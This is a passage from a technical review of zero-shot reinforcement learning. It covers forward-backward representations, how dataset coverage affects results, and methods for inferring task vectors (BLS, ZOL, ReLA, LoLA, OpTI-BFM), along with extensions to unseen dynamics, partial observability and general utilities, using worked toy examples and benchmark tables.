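A failed task doesn't show that the data lacked the necessary steps. TD3 and all three FB methods scored 0 on every small dataset when the goal was in the bottom right of the maze. The steps may have been missing, or the algorithms may have failed to join them. A researcher would have to inspect the recordings to find out. In a finite environment, searching for a route to the goal through the recorded transitions is enough. In a continuous environment, two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same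 state, so the answer depends on how close two states must be for the agent to connect them.

Two datasets for the Kitchen environment control this better. Some recordings in the "partial" dataset complete the whole task, but none in "mixed" do, so there the agent has to combine parts of several. BREEZE scored well above FB in Kitchen, but it also changed the policy and the networks, so we can't credit its success to better handling of unseen actions alone.

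### What exploratory data hides

Earlier offline benchmarks such as D4RL mostly used data from agents that were learning the test task, so copying the recorded actions often worked well. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the data comes from a different task or from none. They built the ExORL datasets with nine exploration strategies so that researchers could label the same transitions with any reward afterwards. This suited zero-shot research, and Touati and colleagues adopted ExORL the same year.

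Exploratory data also transfers much better between tasks than data collected for a single task. Yarats and colleagues trained offline TD3 to make Walker stand, walk, run and flip, using either data from the exploration method Proto or data from an agent learning to stand. Scores were 106 per cent higher on average with the Proto data.

But this variety also hides the problem of unseen actions. Ordinary TD3 has no protection against overestimating their value, yet on ExORL it consistently beat three offline algorithms designed to prevent this. Yarats and colleagues suggest that diverse data makes extrapolation less severe, which would also explain why VC-FB gained so little over FB on the full RND dataset. Yarats and colleagues present ExORL as a different challenge from earlier benchmarks, but don't claim it is a better one.

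Wider exploration doesn't always produce more useful data. On the Jaco arm, random actions gave better results than any of the exploration algorithms. The algorithms had moved the arm outside its workspace, where it received little reward, while random actions kept the hand closer to its starting point. An agent needs varied data from the parts of the environment that matter for its future tasks, but exploration algorithms have no information about which parts those are.

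Jeen describes real datasets as "small and homogeneous". The tests with 100,000 transitions reproduce only the small size, because transitions drawn at random from a large exploratory dataset still cover much of its range. A short log from a factory controller, by contrast, might show one routine thousands of times. OGBench doesn't reproduce this homogeneity either, since its standard recordings come from an expert controller with added noise, according to Zheng and colleagues.

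The test closest to such a log used D4RL data from agents that had learned to walk or run, some only partly and some to expert level. FB failed on every dataset, and its overall score was only 10 per cent of CQL's. MC-FB and VC-FB reached about 56 and 68 per cent of CQL's score, although both had beaten CQL on ExORL. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen suspect that narrow data requires more careful tuning of the penalty.

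Even this test was lenient, because each agent had to do only the task that the recorded agents had been learning. A different reward would require steps that such recordings rarely contain. When Yarats and colleagues used the standing data to train agents for other tasks, the agents did poorly even though they were trained with the new reward. A zero-shot agent would have the same gaps in its data and would not have the new reward during training.

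## Turning a new reward into a task vector

Gaps in the data also matter after training, because the agent usually infers the task vector for a new reward from a sample of recorded states labelled with that reward. The features and the policy network are already fixed, so the task vector alone determines what the agent does. Several recent studies have found that pretrained agents can often perform better with a different task vector from the one the standard inference method produces.

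The standard method is least squares. It picks the z that minimises the average of (r(s) − φ(s) · z)² over the labelled states. The solution is

z = C⁻¹ × (average of r(s)φ(s)),

where C is the matrix of average products of each pair of features. When FB's B is orthonormal, C is the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to FB's usual average of r(s)B(s). For a reward outside the span of the features, some error is unavoidable, and the sample determines where it falls.

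### How common states dominate the fit

Suppose the toy environment has a single feature, horizontal position, which is 0 in s0, −1 in s1 and 1 in s2. The agent moves to s2 for any positive z and to s1 for any negative z. The rewards in s0, s1 and s2 are 0, 1 and 2, so s2 is the goal. Of 100 labelled states, 60 are s0, 36 are s1 and 4 are s2.

The sum of φ(s)r(s) over the sample is 36 × (−1) × 1 + 4 × 1 × 2 = −28, and the sum of φ(s)² is 40. Least squares therefore gives z = −28/40 = −0.7, which sends the agent to the wrong state.

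| z | Fitted rewards in s0, s1, s2 | Total squared error | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 (least squares) | 0, 0.7, −0.7 | 32.4 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0, −0.7, 0.7 | 110.8 | 20 |

The better policy has more than three times the squared error, because it fits the 36 copies of s1 badly. If the sample had contained 20 copies each of s1 and s2, least squares would have given z = 0.5 and the agent would have moved to s2. The reward, the features and the available policies are the same in both cases.

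Tu and colleagues describe this problem for rewards that vary across many states but are high in only a few. Least squares mostly fits the common low-reward states and may give some of them higher fitted rewards than the goal.

### What the loss depends on

Tu and colleagues prove a bound on how much return a poor fit can cost. Let r̂ be the fitted reward and M̂ the visits of the best policy for r̂. Let M* be the visits of the best policy for the true reward r. Then

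loss ≤ (mismatch in visits) × (largest reward error).

The mismatch is the sum of |M̂ − M*| over all states, taken from the starting state where this sum is largest. The proof takes two lines:

loss = Σ (M* − M̂) r = Σ (M* − M̂) r̂ + Σ (M̂ − M*)(r̂ − r)

≤ 0 + Σ |M̂ − M*| × max |r̂ − r|.

The first sum on the right can't be positive, because no policy earns more under r̂ than the best policy for r̂.

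In the example, the visits from s0 are (0, 10, 0) for the chosen policy and (0, 0, 10) for the best one, so the mismatch is 20. The largest reward error is 2.7, in s2. The bound is therefore 20 × 2.7 = 54, although the actual loss is 10.

With a discount of 0.9, the mismatch between two policies is at most 20. At that maximum, the new bound equals the reward term in Di Ventura and colleagues' bound. The new bound is tighter when the two policies visit similar states, and it is zero when they visit identical states equally often, however wrong the fitted reward is. It assumes the agent has a perfect policy for the fitted reward, so it excludes training errors.

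### Separating high rewards from low ones

Least squares reduces the reward error but doesn't account for the mismatch in visits. Measuring that mismatch would require the best policy's visits, which are unknown. Tu and colleagues propose a substitute based on two observations: good policies spend more time in high-reward states, and rewards that rank states similarly tend to produce similar behaviour. They acknowledge that the second is an empirical pattern with no guarantee.

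Their method, BLS (short for "beyond least squares"), has three steps:

1. **Split the labelled states.** The set G contains the states with the highest rewards, and N contains the rest. For goal-reaching tasks, G is the states with the maximum reward. For dense rewards, it is the top 5 per cent.
2. **Fit by least squares.** This gives a starting vector ẑ.
3. **Adjust z.** By gradient descent, the agent reduces

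   log Σ_G exp(−φ(s) · z) + log Σ_N exp(φ(s) · z) + λ × average of (φ(s) · z − φ(s) · ẑ)².

   After each step it rescales z to length 1.

The first term raises the lowest fitted rewards in G, and the second lowers the highest fitted rewards in N. The third keeps the fitted rewards close to the least-squares ones, and λ sets how strongly.

In the toy example, G contains the four copies of s2. Without the rescaling, λ = 1 moves z from −0.7 to about 0.8, so the agent goes to the goal. With λ = 10, z moves only to about −0.5 and the agent still goes to s1. Tu and colleagues similarly found that sparse rewards need a small λ and dense rewards work better with a large one.

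BLS also removes a restriction of least squares, which makes the task vector linear in the reward. Ollivier's *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* identifies this linearity as a clear limit on zero-shot methods. Under least squares, two rewards with the same task vector always get the same policy, but BLS can give them different policies if they are highest in different states. BLS still has to choose among the policies the agent already has.

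### How much better inference helps

On OGBench, BLS raised the average success rate for all five kinds of features. The table gives averages over nine domains.

| Features | Robot's own measurements: least squares | Robot's own measurements: BLS | Camera images: least squares | Camera images: BLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% | 24.5% | 30.3% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% | 23.2% | 23.3% |
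| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% | 33.4% | 39.4% |
| FB | 40.8% | 44.8% | 37.5% | 39.1% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% | 35.7% | 39.8% |

Some individual gains were large. TD-JEPA's success at moving a single cube rose from 20 to 56 per cent, and HILP's success at moving two cubes rose from 3 to 26 per cent. But BLS also made some results worse, such as ICVF's success with the single cube, which fell from 20 to 13 per cent. Tu and colleagues used a different λ for each kind of features, from 0.3 to 20, so a user who has to pick one value for an unfamiliar agent may gain less.

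On the DeepMind Control Suite, BLS improved performance on 18 of 20 tasks and raised the average return from 563 to 619. Nearly three-quarters of that gain came from the eight tasks in which a point moves around a maze, where the average rose from 416 to 518. On the 12 Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped tasks, the average rose only from 661 to 686. The rewards in these tasks change gradually with speed and posture, so least squares probably already ranks the states fairly well.

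On HumEnv, BLS improved the scores of the simulated humanoid controlled by FB-CPR on 42 of 45 reward tasks, raising the average from 0.50 to 0.65 of an expert's. However, the 0.50 came from ordinary least squares, a weak baseline on these tasks. Tirinzoni and colleagues had already used an average of r(s)B(s) that weights each state by e^(10r(s)), so that high-reward states dominate. This weighted average scored 0.61, as did averaging B over the states in G. Starting BLS from the weighted average instead of the least-squares vector raised its score to 0.70. Most of the improvement over least squares therefore seems to come from giving high-reward states more influence, which much simpler rules also do.

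On HumEnv's target poses, FB's shortcut of setting z = B(g) for a known goal g succeeded in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for least squares. Refining B(g) with BLS raised the success rate to 52 per cent, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

Tu and colleagues also compared BLS with an agent trained specifically to reach goals, which receives the goal state directly. Both used HILP on OGBench. The goal-reaching agent succeeded in 37.7 per cent of attempts, BLS in 39.1 per cent and least squares in 31.1 per cent. At least on average, most of the performance apparently lost by handling arbitrary rewards was therefore lost in inferring the task vector. The goal-reaching agent still did better on some manipulation tasks, including moving two cubes.

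### Correcting for where the policy goes

A second way to avoid the bias is to evaluate each candidate task vector by the states its policy would visit. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, show that a trained FB agent can already estimate this. Since F · B is a visit count divided by the state's share of the data, averaging F over starting states and multiplying by 1 − γ turns it into a ratio of shares:

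w_z(s) = (share of π_z's visits that go to s) / (share of s in the data) ≈ (1 − γ) × (average F) · B(s).

A state with w_z(s) = 5 is five times as common under the policy as in the data. Averaging w_z(s)r(s) over the labelled states estimates the policy's average reward without running the policy. The method, ZOL, starts from FB's usual task vector and adjusts z by gradient ascent on this estimate. It subtracts the average reward first, keeps the weights positive, and penalises extreme weights and large departures from the starting vector.

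They illustrate the problem with an agent that moves at random in a ring-shaped region, where most of the recorded states lie near the inner edge. After training FB without rewards, they give it three rewards, shaped like a square, a pair of circles and a cross. With FB's usual task vector, the fitted reward is a smooth blur that mainly reflects where the data are dense. With ZOL's vector, the same B reproduces the three shapes much more sharply. The learned features could therefore express these rewards, but the standard inference failed to find the right weights. They compare only maps of the fitted rewards, so the example does not show how much the agent's return improved.

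Before the adjustments that keep the weights positive, ZOL's w_z is linear in B, so the average of w_z(s)r(s) depends on the reward only through the average of r(s)B(s), which is FB's usual task vector z_r. ZOL's estimate is then proportional to (average F) · z_r, FB's own prediction of how well π_z would do on the fitted reward. If F and the policies were exact, z_r would already be the best choice. Most of ZOL's potential benefit must therefore come from finding a neighbouring policy that training happened to make better, which requires F to predict that policy's visits accurately.

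The measured gains are small. In Asadulaev and colleagues' own tests on eight OGBench domains, FB succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts and ZOL in 47 per cent, but the two methods are about equal when one puzzle domain is excluded. On 16 DeepMind Control tasks, ZOL raised FB's average return from 593 to 627, but the researchers chose some of its settings separately for each task. They also tried 72 settings across the same 16 tasks, and the averages they report for each value of a setting were all between 593 and 597. Much of the reported gain may therefore come from choosing settings task by task, which requires the test rewards.

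Tu and colleagues found no average gain from ZOL on OGBench, where the success rate was 40.2 per cent with ZOL and 40.8 per cent with least squares. But ZOL raised success from 8 to 34 per cent in a scene with a drawer, a window and a cube, and lowered it from 70 to 52 per cent in one version of AntMaze. It also helped with the puzzle, as in the original study.

### Adjusting the task vector by trial and error

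An agent that can act in the environment can measure its mistakes directly, but this is no longer strictly zero-shot learning. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni et al., 2025) proposes two methods that start from the least-squares task vector z and change only z.

**ReLA** corrects for the part of the reward that the fit missed. A policy's Q-value under the true reward is its Q-value under the fitted reward, φ · z_r, plus its Q-value under the remaining error, r − φ · z_r. The pretrained network already predicts the first term, and a small extra network learns the second from new experience. The agent then adjusts z to increase the sum.

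**LoLA** adjusts the task vector without training a new network for Q-values. It randomly samples several task vectors near the current one and runs each one's policy from the same starting state for a fixed number of steps, such as 100. It scores each run by adding the pretrained network's estimate of later rewards to the rewards collected, compares each score with the average of the others, and moves the current vector towards those that did better. This requires returning the environment to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with a real robot.

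Sikchi and colleagues report gains over the zero-shot policy of 10 to 30 per cent on the DeepMind Control Suite and 40 to 50 per cent on HumEnv. After 20 episodes, LoLA had already gained about 10 per cent on the Control Suite and 40 per cent on HumEnv. ReLA's performance dropped at first on the control tasks, mostly in the point maze. Changing the whole policy network instead of z worked much worse. On the humanoid, the agent lost its learned behaviour within a few steps and did not recover quickly.

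Other researchers found smaller gains. Asadulaev and colleagues found that LoLA raised FB's average on the control tasks by 4 per cent and that ReLA lowered it slightly. The next table adds Tu and colleagues' results on OGBench, where ReLA and LoLA had 20 episodes per task.

| Method | What it needs besides labelled states | Gain in its authors' own tests | Success in Tu and colleagues' tests, compared with least squares |
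|---|---|---|---|
| ZOL | A sample of starting states | 45% to 47% on OGBench, 593 to 627 on control tasks | 40.2%, compared with 40.8% (FB only) |
| ReLA | Practice in the environment | 10–30% on control tasks, 40–50% on HumEnv | 20.8%, compared with 28.7% |
| LoLA | Practice, and resets to earlier states | 10–30% on control tasks, 40–50% on HumEnv | 27.7%, compared with 28.7% |
| BLS | Nothing | 28.7% to 35.1% on OGBench | (its own authors' tests) |

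The type of reward probably explains much of the disagreement over ReLA and LoLA. Sikchi and colleagues mostly tested dense rewards, where every episode shows whether a change to z helped. On OGBench, every failed attempt earns the same reward, so 20 episodes may give the agent almost nothing to learn from. The OGBench results are therefore good evidence against using these methods for rare goals, but weak evidence against using them for tasks such as walking.

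### Collecting the labels while acting

All the methods described so far begin with thousands of labelled states. Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, consider an agent that has no labels and no access to its training data. It can learn about the reward only by acting, so it has to choose task vectors that both earn reward and provide information about the reward.

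Their method, OpTI-BFM, repeats three steps:

1. **Update the fit.** After each reward, the agent updates a least-squares estimate ẑ. It also updates V = λI + Σ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ, a matrix that records which features it has observed often. Here λ is a small constant that keeps the first estimates stable.
2. **Choose optimistically.** The agent picks the z with the highest value of

   ψ(s, z) · ẑ + β × √(ψ(s, z)ᵀ V⁻¹ ψ(s, z)),

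   where ψ(s, z) is the successor features of the policy for z. The first part is the predicted return. The second is a bonus for policies that lead to unfamiliar features, and β sets its size.
3. **Act.** It takes one step with the policy for that z.

In the toy environment with one feature per state, suppose the agent has observed a reward of 0 ten times in s0 and a reward of 1 ten times in s1, but has never entered s2. With λ = 1 and β = 2, at the start of the next episode, always going to s1 has a predicted return of 9.1 and a bonus of 6.0, for a total of 15.1. Going to s2 has a predicted return of 0 but a bonus of 20, so the agent tries it and discovers the reward of 2. Without the bonus, it would have kept choosing s1.

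Rupf and colleagues prove that the total return lost over n episodes grows roughly in proportion to d√n, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof covers a version that changes z only at the start of each episode. It assumes that the successor features are exact and that the reward, apart from random noise, lies in the span of the features. It therefore doesn't apply to the poor fits that BLS and ReLA try to correct.

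On Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped, OpTI-BFM matched the usual least-squares policy within five episodes, using at most 5,000 labelled states instead of 50,000. LoLA improved more slowly when it, like OpTI-BFM, started from an uninformed task vector. The saving in labels is smaller compared with Bendib and colleagues, who used only 5,120 labelled states, but those states came from the training data, which OpTI-BFM does not need.

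The method can also follow a reward that changes. Rupf and colleagues gradually raised or lowered the Walker's target speed, and the agent tracked the change well if it gave less weight to older observations. If it discounted them too quickly, its estimate of the task remained too uncertain and it could settle on poor behaviour.

Grigsby and colleagues later used OpTI-BFM in their grid of random rewards. It matched standard inference there too, but its performance was only just levelling off by the end of the six episodes. Rewards that vary independently between cells probably take longer to identify than a reward for a certain speed.

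### When poor inference looks like poor training

Agents with many features often fail, and both inference and training can contribute. Tu and colleagues tested HILP with different numbers of features on a medium-sized AntMaze, and BLS was the better of the two fitting methods. The table gives the full results.

| Number of features, d | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
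| Least squares | 70.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% | 25.3% | 9.2% | 22.0% |
| BLS | 84.7% | 87.7% | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.6% | 82.7% |

The two results at d = 500 use the same features and policy network and differ only in the task vector, so the trained policy was sound and least squares was failing to find a suitable task vector. Part of the reason may be that, with a fixed number of labels, there are a tenth as many labels per weight at d = 500 as at d = 50. This can't be the whole explanation, because least squares did slightly better with 1,000 features than with 500.

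This is an alternative to the explanation given by Bendib and colleagues, who attributed a similar collapse to training the policy with uniformly random task vectors. The HILP agent would also have seemed badly trained if it had been evaluated only with task vectors computed by least squares.

However, the maze result does not overturn theirs, because their agents with behavioural task sampling also used least squares and still performed well with 1,000 features. The two studies also differ in their features, robots and rewards. Asadulaev and colleagues also describe a standard HILP set-up that takes half of its training vectors from goals. If Tu and colleagues trained HILP this way, their agent's training vectors were not all sampled uniformly.

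Both accounts could be partly right. Task vectors from recorded behaviour vary mainly along a limited set of directions, so a policy trained on them may learn to ignore the others. Least-squares errors in those other directions would then do little harm. A policy trained on uniform vectors learns to respond to every direction, so the same errors could change its behaviour completely. No one has reported testing BLS on Bendib and colleagues' failed agents, which would help to settle this. If the agents' scores recovered, that would show their policies were sound.

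The closest evidence comes from Sikchi and colleagues, who separated the two causes on Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped. They froze the policy network and used TD3 to search for the best task vector, with either the true reward or the fitted one. Searching offline with the fitted reward improved the performance of HILP and PSM (proto successor measures) by about 10 to 15 per cent. That gain would have been impossible if each policy had been optimal for its task vector, so training caused part of the shortfall. Searching with the true reward gave consistently better results, so errors in the fitted reward also reduced performance.

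## When more than the reward changes

The work described so far assumes that only the reward is new at test time, that the agent observes the full state, and that the objective is a discounted sum of rewards. Jeen argues that real-world agents often observe only part of the state and may not know that the dynamics (how the environment responds to actions) have changed. Recent work relaxes each of these assumptions, usually by giving the agent more information or more computation at test time.

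### Why one policy averages over environments

Suppose the toy environment comes in two versions. In version A, the action "left" leads from s0 to s1 and "right" leads to s2. In version B, the destinations are swapped. The agent can't observe the version, and the dataset contains both equally often. A network trained on this data learns that either move leads to s1 or s2 with equal probability, so for both moves it predicts 0, 5 and 5 visits to s0, s1 and s2. With rewards of 0, 1 and −2 in those states, each move seems to be worth 5 − 10 = −5, so the agent stays in s0 and earns 0. In either version, one of the moves would earn 10. The prediction of −5 is correct on average, so a larger network or more of the same data wouldn't help.

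Grigsby and colleagues designed ColorGrid, their grid of random rewards, to make this problem severe. The agent moves continuously through 81 square cells, but a hidden permutation scrambles the cell positions it observes. Its observed position changes smoothly within a cell and jumps to an unrelated cell when it crosses a boundary. There are 81!, or about 6 × 10^120, possible permutations, and without knowing the current one, the agent can almost never predict its observed position after a crossing. This is why FB-type agents, which handled new rewards in a single fixed grid, failed when the data came from several grids.

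Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, found the same failure in mazes whose walls and doorways differ between layouts. The agent observes only its coordinates. FB learned nearly the same policy and Q-values for every layout, and did no better than random movement. Bobrin and colleagues also extend Touati and Ollivier's error bound to k environments:

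average loss in return ≤ 3R/(1 − γ) × (ε_k + Δ).

Here R is the largest reward, and ε_k is the smallest worst-case error that one F and one B can achieve across all k environments. Adding an environment can raise ε_k but never lower it. Δ is the error from imperfect training, which can shrink if the new environment brings more data. As Bobrin and colleagues acknowledge, the bound therefore doesn't show that adding environments must reduce performance.

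### Telling the policy which environment it is in

Both research groups respond by estimating the environment from the agent's recent experience. Bobrin and colleagues' method, Belief-FB, works in three steps:

1. **Summarise a recording.** A transformer reads a set of transitions from one environment, without rewards and in any order, and outputs a vector h.
2. **Train the summary.** A second network has to predict next states with the help of h, so h needs to capture how this environment responds to actions.
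3. **Train FB.** F receives h as well as the task vector z. B stays the same for all environments, because results got worse when it also received h.

A variant, Rotation-FB, also draws the practice task vectors from a cluster around h instead of from the whole sphere. Different environments then use different regions of the space of task vectors, so they interfere with each other less. If the clusters are too tight, however, the agent practises too few behaviours in each environment.

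At test time, the agent receives one recording of random exploration in the new environment. The table gives scores in environments from the training data and in new ones. The layout varies in the point maze, the direction of the wind pushing a four-legged robot varies in AntWind, and the friction varies in the manipulation scene.

| Method | Point maze: seen, new | AntWind: seen, new | Scene: seen, new |
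|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.20, 0.10 | 390, 250 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| HILP | 0.45, 0.25 | 410, 410 | 0.50, 0.30 |
| FB with the environment's number | 0.92, 0.08 | 780, 50 | 0.95, 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.76, 0.45 | 680, 550 | 0.60, 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88, 0.55 | 740, 640 | 0.70, 0.55 |

The third row shows that FB can handle many environments when it is given a number identifying the current one. This agent fails in new environments because their numbers carry no information about them. A summary of the dynamics works better because similar environments have similar summaries. For AntWind, the learned summaries lie close to a circle, and their positions around it match the wind's direction, even for directions missing from the training data.

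This is good evidence of generalisation across environments, but the tests use few rewards. The AntWind robot only has to walk forwards, and the maze tasks require reaching distant goals. The method also needs a recording collected in the new environment. In the mazes, performance was poor with recordings shorter than one training episode, and recordings longer than an episode brought no further gain.

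Grigsby and colleagues update their estimate at every step while the agent acts. A sequence model reads the history so far and outputs a context vector. It learns by inferring the action that connects two successive states and by predicting a learned summary of the next state. Both tasks are easier when the context identifies the environment. The agent treats the context as part of the state, and the rest of its training stays the same. In ColorGrid, this restored the agent's ability to adapt, and performance on new combinations of permutation and reward improved as the number of training combinations grew.

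They also trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid under varying wind and gravity and measured how closely it followed motion recordings. The table gives the average error in the positions of its joints, so lower is better.

| Training | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No variation in wind or gravity | 117.2 | 194.7 |
| Varied wind and gravity | 132.7 | 151.6 |
| Varied wind and gravity, with context | 121.5 | 145.9 |

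Training on varied conditions raised the error by 13 per cent in familiar conditions but lowered it by 22 per cent in unfamiliar ones. Averaging over environments helps in unfamiliar conditions because it makes the policy less dependent on any one set of conditions. The context vector removed 72 per cent of the added error in familiar conditions and slightly improved results in unfamiliar ones, though Grigsby and colleagues do not report how much these figures varied between runs.

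A robot can also compensate for some changes without estimating them. When Li and colleagues attached 4 kg to their robot's torso, it lost its balance within 5 seconds of standing on one leg. After a search for a better task vector, it balanced for over 15 seconds with the same network. The search requires trial runs, so this is not zero-shot adaptation.

### When the agent can't observe the whole state

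With a hidden wind or maze layout, the agent observes only part of the state. Sensors can also be noisy, drop out or fail to measure something important. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) distinguishes two ways this harms FB. If F and the policy receive incomplete observations, the agent misjudges where its actions lead. If B receives them, it computes the wrong task vector. For example, a single snapshot of joint positions may be the same whether a robot is running or standing still. B then gives both states the same vector and can't express a reward for speed.

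To address this, the researchers added memory to F, B and the policy. Each receives a running summary of the last 32 observations and actions, which a small recurrent network called a GRU updates at every step. A simpler alternative gives the networks the last four observations and actions directly. The researchers tested both methods on data from random network distillation, either adding noise to every observation or replacing the whole observation with zeros a fifth of the time.

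| Robot and problem | FB | FB with last four observations | FB with memory | FB with full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, noise | 339 | 427 | 434 | 637 |
| Walker, dropouts | 76 | 519 | 511 | 637 |
| Quadruped, noise | 155 | 522 | 711 | 729 |
| Quadruped, dropouts | 117 | 345 | 673 | 729 |
| Cheetah, noise | 213 | 116 | 150 | 474 |
| Cheetah, dropouts | 182 | 109 | 173 | 474 |

Memory almost solved the problem on the Quadruped and helped a great deal on the Walker, where four observations worked about as well. It didn't help on the Cheetah, where plain FB scored slightly higher. Memory also raised training time from about 6 hours to 20. Replacing the GRU with a transformer or another modern sequence model reduced performance, and training collapsed when both F and B used one. Jeen and colleagues suspect that the two learned summaries then combine into a degenerate representation,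 but haven't confirmed this.

They also tested hidden changes in the robots' bodies, using training data from robots with 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual mass and damping. On robots with the usual values, plain FB scored 476 on the Cheetah and 637 on the Walker, about the same as FB trained directly on those robots. On the Quadruped it scored 551, compared with 729 for FB trained directly. Plain FB did far better here than in ColorGrid, where its performance collapsed. This is probably because a somewhat heavier robot needs similar actions, so an average of them still works, whereas the average of two correct routes through a maze can lead into a wall.

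Doubling mass and damping took them outside the training range, and plain FB's scores fell to 369 on the Cheetah, 316 on the Walker and 333 on the Quadruped. Adding memory raised them to 586, 478 and 704. With memory, the Cheetah and Quadruped scores were slightly higher than those of FB trained directly on the heavy robots. Jeen and colleagues think this is because it was hard for the exploration algorithm to collect varied data with such heavy robots.

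### Practising on labelled rewards

Meta-reinforcement learning can also handle new environments if its training tasks vary both the environment and the reward. The policy has a memory of past states, actions and rewards, from which it learns to identify the environment and the reward within a few episodes. A zero-shot agent with OpTI-BFM, which infers the task vector while acting, faces the same test but has trained without labelled rewards.

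In ColorGrid, meta-learning had nearly the opposite strengths to FB-type agents. It generalised well to new permutations, but only after training on a varied mixture of permutations and rewards. Meta-learning also improved substantially when the agent collected its own data. But on standard robot tasks, zero-shot agents did much worse when trained on data they had collected themselves, because their policies didn't explore widely enough.

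Grigsby and colleagues' hybrid, MetaBFM, trains one policy that can work in either way. It combines the context vector with TD-JEPA's successor features and adds a second network for Q-values, Q_R. The policy learns to maximise

(1 − α) × ψ(s, a, z) · z + α × Q_R,

where Q_R predicts the future sum of (1 − β) × a curiosity bonus + β × the labelled reward. Training uses many values of α and β between 0 and 1, and the policy receives them as inputs. At test time, setting both to 0 gives a zero-shot agent that follows an inferred task vector. Setting both to 1 gives a meta-learning agent, and setting α to 1 and β to 0 makes the agent explore.

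| Environment | Labelled rewards in training | Result on similar tasks | Result on different rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a wind | Goals in three quarters of a circle | Nearly matches meta-learning | Far better than meta-learning at goals in the missing quarter |
| Walker with varied bodies | Walking forwards | Similar to meta-learning | Learns to crouch and walk backwards, where meta-learning fails |
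| MetaWorld, a robot arm at a table | 45 manipulation tasks | Similar to meta-learning | Fails at five new tasks, but improves at reaching given positions |

The results for similar tasks come from the meta-learning setting, and those for different rewards come from the zero-shot setting. On the Walker, the zero-shot agent was noticeably worse at walking forwards, so training on a labelled reward still helps with that reward. On different rewards, the zero-shot agent kept improving for much longer than its training trials lasted. In the wind task, for instance, training trials lasted three episodes, but performance levelled off only after more than 20.

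Better task inference is unlikely to fix the MetaWorld failure. Success on the five new manipulation tasks stayed near zero at every level of randomness the researchers tried in the inference. The agent adapted to a new reward for moving its gripper to a hidden position, but the researchers had chosen these positions from places it visited while exploring. The agent therefore seems able to combine familiar movements in new ways, but a new skill may require behaviour it never practised. The MetaWorld results come from a single training run.

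MetaBFM collects its own data and uses labelled rewards, so it is not evidence that reward-free offline training is enough. Someone also has to choose α and β for each deployment, and Grigsby and colleagues note that this may require test tasks with known rewards.

### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Some objectives can't be written as a sum of rewards, such as exploring as evenly as possible, matching another agent's distribution of visits, or spending a fixed share of the time in some region. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends FB to any differentiable function of a policy's distribution of visits, which the paper calls a general utility.

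The FB theorem doesn't cover these objectives because its proof starts with the return written as visits times reward. If an agent tosses a coin at the start to choose between two policies, its expected return is the average of their returns, so it can't exceed the higher one. Some deterministic policy is therefore always optimal, and FB's greedy rule can pick the best action in each state.

Suppose the toy agent should divide its time equally between s1 and s2, averaged over many attempts. The deterministic policies give visits of (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) or (0, 0, 10), while tossing a coin between the two moves gives an average of (0, 5, 5). If the reward is equal in s1 and s2, the coin toss gets the same total reward as either move, so the greedy rule does not favour it. An exact FB representation can therefore lack a policy that meets this objective.

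Soft FB adds a bonus for randomness. Its policy for z chooses each action with probability

π_z(a | s) ∝ exp(F(s, a, z) · z + H_z(s, a)),

where H_z(s, a) is the discounted sum of the policy's future randomness, measured by entropy. If the representation is exact, this family contains every policy that gives each action a positive probability. To see why, take such a policy π and let the reward for action a in state s be log π(a | s). For any other policy π′, the return plus the bonus equals

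−(expected discounted sum of KL(π′ ‖ π) over the states that π′ visits).

KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so π is the best policy for this reward. For a toy agent that stays in s0 with probability 1 per cent and otherwise chooses between two moves with equal probability, the rewards are log 0.01 ≈ −4.6 for staying and log 0.495 ≈ −0.7 for each move. Adding a little randomness to the optimal policy for a general utility changes its visits only slightly, so soft FB contains a policy that is arbitrarily close to optimal.

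The proof shows that a suitable task vector exists but gives no formula for it, so the agent has to search. Bagatella and colleagues sample 1,024 task vectors, estimate which states each one's policy would visit, score those visits with the objective and keep the best vector. The agent can estimate the visits without trial runs in the environment, either by weighting recorded states by F · B or by using a separate generative model of visits. The length of a vector now matters, because short vectors give nearly random policies and vectors of length 1 give nearly deterministic ones.

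They first tested this in an environment where the agent chooses a point on a plane, jumps to it and stays there. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Objective | FB | FB with visit model | Soft FB | Soft FB with visit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Copy a deterministic agent | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Copy a random agent | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Explore evenly | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
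| Seek a goal, but for less than 90% of the time | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Divide time between a goal and elsewhere | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

Exploration needed both soft FB and the visit model. None of FB's policies was suitable, and soft FB couldn't reliably identify its best policy without the visit model. The score of 0.65 is uncertain because results varied widely between the three training runs.

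Soft FB's gains on simulated robots depend on the measure. With the visit model, soft FB scored 18.0 on the Walker for the joint entropy of states and actions, and FB scored 9.9. But random actions raise this score even if the robot goes nowhere new. For the entropy of states alone, soft FB scored 14.0, FB scored 12.6, and an FB policy picked at random scored 13.0. In the maze, the difference in state entropy was smaller than the uncertainty. FB also did about as well as soft FB on objectives that required the robot to move in two directions or limit its forward movement, so randomness may not be necessary for these.

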